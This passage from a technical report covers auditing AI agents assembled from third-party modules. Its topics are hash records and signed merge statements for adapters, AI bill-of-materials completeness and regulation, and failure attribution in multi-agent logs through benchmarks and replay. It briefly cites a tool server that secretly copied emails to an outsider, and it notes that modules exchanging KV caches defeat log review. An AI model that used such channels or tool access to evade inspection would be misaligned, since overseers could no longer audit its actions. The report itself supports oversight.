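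Comparing the record with what is installed would reveal a changed module, but not whether the change is harmful. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) recommends this comparison as a defense against attacks such as one in which a tool server for the email service Postmark secretly copied messages to an outsider. If an update adds the copying, the server's hash will no longer match the recorded one, but the same is true after any ordinary update, so someone has to look at what changed.

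### Where the adapters' hashes stop working

The merged model's hash on line 4 can't be connected to the adapters' hashes on lines 2 and 3, so a reader who confirms all three still can't tell whether the adapters are in the model. If the company had merged a third adapter and left it off the list, every hash would still match.

A signed statement of the merge closes most of this gap. It would contain:

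- the hash of the finished model (7d20…);
- the hashes of the base model and both adapters;
- the merge rule and the strength of each adapter;
- the version of the merging software and the number format;
- the random seed, if the rule drops changes at random as DARE does.

With this information and the files, a reader can repeat the merge. For a plain sum the calculation is

$$W = W_0 + \lambda_1 \Delta_1 + \lambda_2 \Delta_2,$$

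where $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the changes made by the adapters and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the recorded strengths. In the toy matrices from the first section, the number in the top right corner is $1 - 2 + 1 = 0$ when both strengths are 1. If the company had wrongly recorded the letters adapter at half strength, the reader would get $1 - 2 + 0.5 = -0.5$ and know that something in the statement was false.

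An unlisted third adapter would also show up, because the repeated merge would give different numbers unless the adapter's changes were too small to survive rounding, and then it would hardly matter. Repeating the merge gives far stronger evidence than estimating the ingredients from the finished weights, where a missing candidate can go unnoticed. It works only if all the inputs are still available, so the company should keep its own copies in case the hobbyist deletes the adapter from the registry. Different hardware may round a few numbers differently, so the hashes won't match and the reader will have to compare the weights within a small tolerance.

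SLSA's format suits a merge statement. The finished model is the subject, the merge rule and strengths are the settings, and the base model and adapters are the inputs. But SLSA makes the list of inputs optional and requires only a best effort at completeness, so a company could publish a valid build statement for its merged model without naming either adapter. Anyone who requests a merge statement should ask for the inputs explicitly.

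The choice of signer matters most when the reader can't repeat the merge, for example because one adapter is confidential. If the freight company signs, the signature shows only that the company stands by its account. A signature from a build service that ran the merge is better evidence, though the reader then has to trust the service. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) describes several systems that produce such evidence for training. AIBoMGen writes a signed bill of materials during training, with hashes of the materials used. AICert uses special hardware to tie the training settings and the hashes of the data to the resulting model. Merging takes far less computing than training, so the same approach should be easier to apply to merges.

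Checking a signature or repeating the merge does not test how the composite behaves. The merged adapters could pass every check here and still produce the effects described in the section on merged behaviours.

### How complete real records are

Erfan and colleagues measured what information public models provide. They ran a tool from the security foundation OWASP on all 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The tool collects the information it finds on a model's page into a CycloneDX list and scores the list out of 100.

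The average was 54.3, which sounds like half a record but is less than that. The tool awards up to 20 points each for required fields, metadata and basic facts, 30 for the model card and 10 for links. It can fill in much of this automatically, such as the format's name and the model's address. A record with the lowest coverage found in every category would get

$$20 + 8 + 14.3 + 1.8 + 5 = 49.1$$

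points, and a 5% penalty for missing fields reduces this to 46.6. That is exactly the lowest score in the study, so the scale in effect began at 46.6. The best score was 68.7.

| Field | Records that have it (%) |
|---|---|
| Name, type and version | 100 |
| Any description | 99.99 |
| Licence | 73.14 |
| Training datasets | 39.35 |
| Technical limitations | 16.74 |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.76 |
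| A description with real content | 0.22 |

Nearly every record had something in the description field, but only 211 had more than a placeholder.

Some of the gaps probably come from the tool. Seven model-card fields, including intended use and evaluation metrics, were empty in every record. Very likely, at least some of the nearly 98,000 model pages described one of those two, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the tool extracts information may affect which fields appear. The tool may also partly explain the 0.22%.

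The scored fields also don't include a hash or a base model, so a publisher could get full marks without identifying the file or its parent, the two facts that matter most for a merge. The study is good evidence that records are thin, but it doesn't measure their accuracy, because it checks only whether a field has content. The wrong-base adapter in *Audit Before You Merge* would have scored as well as a correctly labelled one.

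### What is a duty and what is advice

In 2025 and 2026, official bodies issued plenty of advice on component records for AI but imposed few requirements. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) quotes CISA's view from 2023 that software bills of materials should include AI models and their dependencies, including data. The G7's cybersecurity agencies outlined such a record in *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and published the detailed list of its elements in May 2026. CISA's update, published that July, adds no elements for AI and refers readers to the G7 list.

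Both 2026 lists are voluntary. The G7 group writes that its elements "are not mandatory", and CISA writes that its elements create no new requirements. The French agency ANSSI announced the G7 list in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), which calls the elements "minimum requirements". This could easily mislead a reader who doesn't open the list itself.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets the clearest duty. According to CISA's summary, it requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include a software bill of materials in their technical documentation. The Act was adopted in 2024, and this duty applies from December 2027. The list must cover at least the top-level dependencies. For the illustrative agent, a manufacturer could arguably list the merged model as one top-level component without naming the adapters. The freight company,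 which only uses its agent, is probably not a manufacturer under the Act, though the vendor that sells the plugin might be.

The EU's AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems, but not a bill of materials. The documentation must explain, where relevant, how the provider used, integrated or modified third parties' pre-trained systems and tools. This would cover a merge more directly than the Cyber Resilience Act does, but an agent that fills in customs forms for a private company is unlikely to count as high-risk. The law firm note *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) contrasts the voluntary G7 guidance with AI Act duties that "will be binding once in effect", and suggests that following the guidance could help companies comply.

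| Document | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Legal duty for manufacturers, from December 2027 | A bill of materials covering at least the top-level dependencies |
| AI Act (EU) | Legal duty for high-risk systems, once in effect | An account of third-party models and tools, in no set format |
| G7 list, May 2026 | Recommendation | 50 elements, including model hashes and lineage |
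| CISA list, July 2026 | Recommendation | Hashes, producers, licences and all dependencies |

### Whether records should be compulsory

The case for a wider duty is that the people who could fill in a record gain little from doing so. The university group knows its adapter's base model and training data, but the freight company is the one harmed if that information is missing. Erfan and colleagues' figures show the result of leaving the choice to publishers. A bill of materials is also much more useful when it is complete. CISA wants someone who hears of a new flaw to be able to check the list and conclude that the agent doesn't contain the affected component, but a single unlisted adapter can make that conclusion wrong.

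Requiring a bill of materials would burden software companies less than individuals. Erfan and colleagues generated nearly 98,000 lists with a free tool, so producing the file takes little effort. Finding the facts to put in it takes more, particularly for modules whose makers no longer work on them, and CISA wants a new list for every release. A hobbyist who faced legal liability for an incomplete model card might stop publishing. It would make more sense to place the duty on the company that assembles and sells a composite, since it has all the files.

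Companies may also object that a list of components reveals how their product works. This is a real concern for a merged model, because the choice of adapters and strengths may be most of what the company contributed. But the record can be compulsory without being public. CISA's guidance allows companies to limit who can see a list and to withhold information if they disclose that they are doing so. A company could give its merge statement to an auditor, who would repeat the merge and confirm the result without publishing the statement.

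The most serious objection is that a bill of materials can give false assurance. If a law requires every field to be filled in, suppliers will fill them in, but the placeholder descriptions on Hugging Face suggest that much of the content would be uninformative. Customers might then trust an agent just because it has a record. Erfan and colleagues warn against treating the existence of a record as evidence that it is complete, and the G7 group writes that a bill of materials isn't sufficient unless it is connected to tools such as vulnerability scanners. CISA's signature element doesn't solve this, since a signed list can still be wrong.

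These objections apply most to long compulsory lists with fields nobody can check. They apply less to a short list of hashes, inputs and merge settings, because an auditor with the files can test every line. Someone merging two adapters already has all this information and can save it in a few lines of text, but it may be impossible to recover a year later.

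## Tracing a failure to the module that caused it

When the freight company's agent submits a wrong form, a bill of materials lists the agent's modules but doesn't show which one caused the mistake. To find out, the company needs a log of what each module did and someone who can interpret it. Researchers call this "failure attribution". *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark that tests whether a language model can read the log of a failed task and identify the agent responsible and the step where things went wrong.

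### 184 failures and three experts

The failures come from 127 multi-agent systems, in which several agents with different roles take turns on one task. A program called CaptainAgent assembled 126 of them, and each contributed one log, according to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026). The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system with separate agents for jobs such as operating a web browser and reading local files.

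These agents count as modules here, but they vary less than the freight company's. In the systems that CaptainAgent assembled, every agent ran on GPT-4o, so the agents differed mainly in their instructions and tools. The labels identify an agent's role, such as web browser agent, rather than a particular adapter or skill.

Zhang and colleagues define responsibility by what would have happened otherwise. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if a run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the same run after someone corrects the mistake that agent $i$ made at step $t$. The mistake is decisive if

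$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0.$$

If a run contains several decisive mistakes, the earliest one counts, and the agent that made it is the responsible one.

Three experts divided the logs among themselves and named an agent, a step and a reason for each failure. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed those until they agreed. The work took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per log. The experts judged from the logs how the experiment in the definition would have turned out, rather than running it.

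### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the logs in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it found, or repeatedly picked which half of the log contained the mistake until one step remained. The table shows results averaged over both kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Right agent (%) | Right step (%) |
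|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6 | 11.6 |
| Whole log at once | 53.5 | 8.7 |
| One step at a time | 32.1 | 14.2 |
| Repeated halving | 40.5 | 13.6 |

The two figures people usually quote from this study, 53.5% and 14.2%, therefore come from different methods. Reading the whole log helped the model compare the agents, but with this method the model found the exact step less often than guessing would. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods scored close to zero.

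The verdicts were more useful when added together. Across all the Magentic-One failures, each method correctly identified the agent that made decisive mistakes most often. A company with dozens of failed forms could use such a count to decide which module to inspect first, even if many of the individual verdicts were wrong.

Scores rose sharply in 2026. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first has a model link each step to the earlier steps whose content it used. The model then marks suspicious steps, traces their sources and effects along these links, and chooses the decisive one. In one Who&When log, a browser agent retrieved a table of films at step 12, an assistant overlooked one film in it at step 16, and the wrong total appeared at step 19. The links led from the total back to the table. Because the table was correct, the method chose step 16, as the experts had.

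With the model GLM-5.2, this method found the right agent in 72.3% of the Who&When logs and the right step in 52.7%. Newer models explain part of the gain, since repeated halving, one of the 2025 methods, found the right step in 37.5% of logs when run with Qwen3.8-Max. Deng and colleagues pool all the logs, which gives short ones more weight, but pooling would raise the best 2025 step score only to about 16%. The new method is still much less accurate on long logs, finding the right step in 17.2% of those with 33 to 130 steps.

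On 300 text runs from a later benchmark, Who&When Pro, the same method scored 85.4% for identifying the agent and 80.3% for identifying the step. According to *ReCast* (2026), each run in Who&When Pro is a successful run that failed after an error was inserted. This makes the labels more certain, but the figures need more caution because an inserted error can leave traces that a natural one would not.

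Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found such traces in two of the benchmark's eight text systems, which supply 57% of its text runs. They trained a simple classifier on the words in each step. It scored each step separately, so it could not check a claim against the rest of the run, yet it found the faulty step in 95% of runs from one system and in all runs from the other. GPT-4.1 found the faulty step in only 58.8% of the second system's runs, so models don't necessarily use these traces, and Deng and colleagues' method may not either. But a high score on inserted errors is weak evidence that a method can find natural ones. On another benchmark, a similar classifier found 65.7% of the inserted errors and 20.0% of the natural ones.

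### One wrong duty and three culprits

Suppose the freight company's agent has separate modules for searching, planning and writing, and it has to declare goods worth €10,000. The current duty rate is 6%, so the correct duty is €600.

| Step | Module | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search | Returned a rate of 4% from a page dated 2025 |
| 2 | Planning | Accepted the 4%, which matched a note it had saved from an earlier shipment, and calculated a duty of €400 |
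| 3 | Writing | Entered €400 in the form, although its instructions require it to check that every rate is current |

The search module made the first error. But if the planning module trusts its own note over any search result, correcting that error would not have saved the task, because the planning module would still have used 4%. Correcting the planning module's step would have saved the task, because the writing module would then have entered €600. The writing module should have checked the rate.

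Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, either the search module or the planning module could be responsible. Their formula corrects one mistake, but they add that the later actions are also corrected. If they are, the planning module would abandon its old note once the search was right, and the search module would be responsible. If the later modules run unchanged, the planning module is responsible.

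Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a different rule for their benchmark of 220 failures. If a later module was supposed to catch a mistake and could still have done so, they blame the later module. Under this rule, the writing module is at fault.

All three answers are useful to the company because each suggests a different repair. It could restrict searches to the official tariff, delete the planning module's old notes, or block any form whose rates nobody has checked. A report that names only one "responsible" module should therefore state which rule it used.

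Experts also disagree when they work from the same instructions. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently labelled every step of 289 logs, and they differed about which step caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases. Sometimes they disagreed about the right approach. For example, one might expect the agent to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code. The paper concludes that scores on earlier benchmarks were low because the benchmarks accepted only one right answer, not because the models were weak. Accepting only one answer plausibly did lower the scores, but Deng and colleagues scored much higher on the original single-answer labels, which shows that better models and methods could also raise them considerably.

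### Rerunning the task with one module replaced

The company can test a suspicion directly by changing one module and running the task again:

1. Restore everything to the state just before the suspected module acted.
2. Replace the module, or correct its output, and let the rest of the agent continue unchanged. Repeat this several times.
3. Do the same with the original module or output.
4. Subtract the second success rate from the first.

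If the form comes out right in four of five reruns with the previous version of a skill and in one of five with the current version, restoring the previous version raises the success rate by 60 percentage points.

The third step is necessary because an agent may succeed on a second attempt by luck. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) measured how often this happens in a simulated back office for an online shop. They returned each of 62 failed runs to a randomly chosen step and repeated the agent's original action. The agent then succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without this control, a useless correction could have seemed to repair more than a quarter of the failures.

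Canale and Soulis asked 13 models to choose one action in each failed run and replace it. Grok 4.7 did best, with a gain of 51.3 points over the control, though no difference between any two models was statistically reliable. In one run, nine models rewrote the agent's email to the customer, and with each rewrite the agent succeeded in at least four of five reruns. Another model changed the refund the agent had made one step earlier. The agent failed all five reruns with this change, but succeeded in three of five when it repeated its original refund.

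A successful replay shows that a change works, but not that the changed step caused the failure. In the customs example, correcting the writing module's step would also produce the right form. Canale and Soulis make this distinction, and their results illustrate it. GPT-6 Astra most often chose the same step as the other models, but it came eighth at repairing the runs.

Comparing reruns only with the original failure can also make a step look like the cause when it isn't. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, points out that rerunning from an early step also reruns every later step, and those may turn out differently. If the planning module makes a bad choice half the time, rerunning from a harmless greeting before it will avoid the bad choice in half the reruns. Shah therefore attributes the failure to the latest step from which a rerun still clearly changes the outcome. The control in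 step 3 deals with the same problem, because both sets of reruns repeat the later steps.

Testing modules one at a time misses failures that require two corrections. For example, if the form has both a wrong duty rate and a wrong exchange rate, fixing either one still leaves a wrong form. In other failures, either of two corrections is enough. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, distinguish these cases by testing pairs as well as single messages. With $n$ candidates and $r$ repeats of each test, trying every single candidate and every pair takes

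$$r\left(1 + n + \frac{n(n-1)}{2}\right)$$

runs, where the 1 is the unchanged agent. For the seven components in the company's bill of materials and five repeats, that is 145 runs, compared with 40 for single replacements alone.

Li and colleagues reduce the number of replays by using a record of which messages fed into which. They skip messages that could not have reached the faulty result and pairs that could not have combined to cause it. On 90 artificial cases, skipping these cut the average from 56.3 replays to 25.3, and the method still found every smallest set of corrections. But when they hid 10% of the links between messages, the share of completely correct answers fell from 100% to 55%. They also had a correct version of each faulty message to substitute, which a company investigating a real failure may not have.

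Reproducing the outside world is often harder than doing enough runs. Canale and Soulis could restore their simulated shop exactly, and they checked that every earlier result was identical before changing anything. Shah excludes tools with real side effects. The freight company can't submit the same form to the customs office 145 times, so it would need a simulated office and saved responses from the exchange-rate server. If a replacement module sends the server a request that the original didn't, there is no saved response to return. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) treats deciding which reconstructed states are faithful enough for such an analysis as a separate problem.

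Replay also helps only if someone tests the right steps. When Chen and colleagues let a model rerun the system to check possible causes of a failure, its accuracy in identifying the step responsible rose only from 30.3% to 33.3%.

### What each handover should leave in the log

Many logs contain only what each agent wrote. Chen and colleagues judge that in at least 21% of the Who&When failures, a developer could not reliably find the cause from such a log. They measured the loss on their own benchmark by removing information from complete logs:

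| Log given to the model | Right agent (%) | Right step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 66 | 30 |
| Without the description of the agents and the system | 57 | 23 |
| Without the agents' inputs | 56 | 19 |
| Without either | 54 | 17 |

Inputs matter because a module may have worked correctly with bad information. If the search module had removed the date from its result, the planning module could not have detected that the rate was old.

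For an agent built from other people's modules, the log also needs each module's exact version and its permissions. An entry for step 2 of the customs log might look like this (the hash is invented):

| Field | Entry | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Module and version | Planning module, 41d7… | Which file to inspect or replace in a rerun |
| Input | The 4% rate with its page date, and the saved note | Whether the module could have noticed the problem |
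| Output | A duty of €400 | What the next module received |
| Permission | May read notes and request searches; may not submit forms | Whether the module could have corrected the problem |

The bill of materials connects the hash to a publisher. For trained modules, routing and adapter-switch records show which weights were active. The log should also keep each module's instructions, because without them nobody could tell that the writing module was supposed to check the rate.

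### Two proposals for better records

In March 2026, Schuler and colleagues proposed placing a checkpoint, which they call a symbolic seam, between modules. A module can pass on only an object with declared fields and permitted values. The seam checks the object against a set of rules that has its own version number, then records which version it applied and the evidence for the result.

In the customs example, the search module would have to supply a rate, a source and a date, and a rule could require the date to be in the current year. The 2025 page would fail this check before reaching the planning module. When the rules changed, the company could test the affected checkpoint without retesting the whole agent. But a wrong rate would still pass through the seam if the page had a current date. The seam also wouldn't check the planning module's saved note unless notes had to pass through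 a seam. Schuler and colleagues acknowledge that practical tools for building seams don't exist yet.

Mih, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Accountability*, address a different problem, which is that a customer or regulator may not trust the company's own log. Their document is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It is not a standard itself, and it expires on January 6, 2027 unless someone updates it. It proposes separate records to answer four questions about an action:

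- CAN: did the agent have permission?
- WHO: which person authorised this exact action?
- WHAT: what did the agent do?
- AUDIT: did the software running the agent enforce the rules?

Every record refers to the same hash of the action, so an outsider can match the records even if different parties signed them. The company can just sign its records, or it can register them with an independent transparency service, which issues a receipt that lets an outsider confirm what a record contained at registration. The company could not then change the €400 to €600 after a complaint without detection.

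Mih and colleagues warn that matching hashes don't prove that the records are true or complete. Their draft is also unfinished, with requirements for the WHO record but only placeholders for the other three. To trace the wrong duty, the company would need a record of why the agent believed the rate was 4%, which the draft mentions only as a possible extension.

Both designs are still proposals. They would work well together, since a seam controls what one module may pass to the next, and the IETF draft covers how to make the resulting records credible to outsiders.

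### Modules that exchange activations

A readable log depends on modules exchanging text or other data that a person can inspect. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) describes a way for language models to communicate without text, by converting one model's KV cache (its stored intermediate results) and fusing it with another model's cache. Across the tasks and model pairs tested, this gave better results than exchanging text and was more efficient, so developers have a reason to adopt it.

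If the search and planning modules communicated this way, the company could still save the cache, hash it and record which module sent it. But the log would contain a large block of numbers instead of "4%, from a page dated 2025". A reviewer could not see whether the date had reached the planning module, and a check at the seam could not detect a missing date.

Tools for reading a model's internal activations are not yet dependable enough to fill this gap. In the merging experiments described earlier, even the best activation oracle on Qwen3-8B usually failed to extract the concealed word. That test used a single model's activations, and a cache passed between two models might be easier or harder to read.

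Replay would still work, because the company could check the outcome without understanding the message. It could have the search module process the correct tariff page, pass the new cache to the planning module and check whether the form was correct. It would also have to test the converter between the two caches, which is another module that could introduce an error. These tests could show which module to replace, but not what in the cache had caused the planning module's error.

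The company could require the search module to write a text summary alongside the cache, but the planning module might act on something the summary left out. For customs forms, where a single wrong figure costs money, it makes more sense to keep the handovers in text, even though this makes the agent slower.
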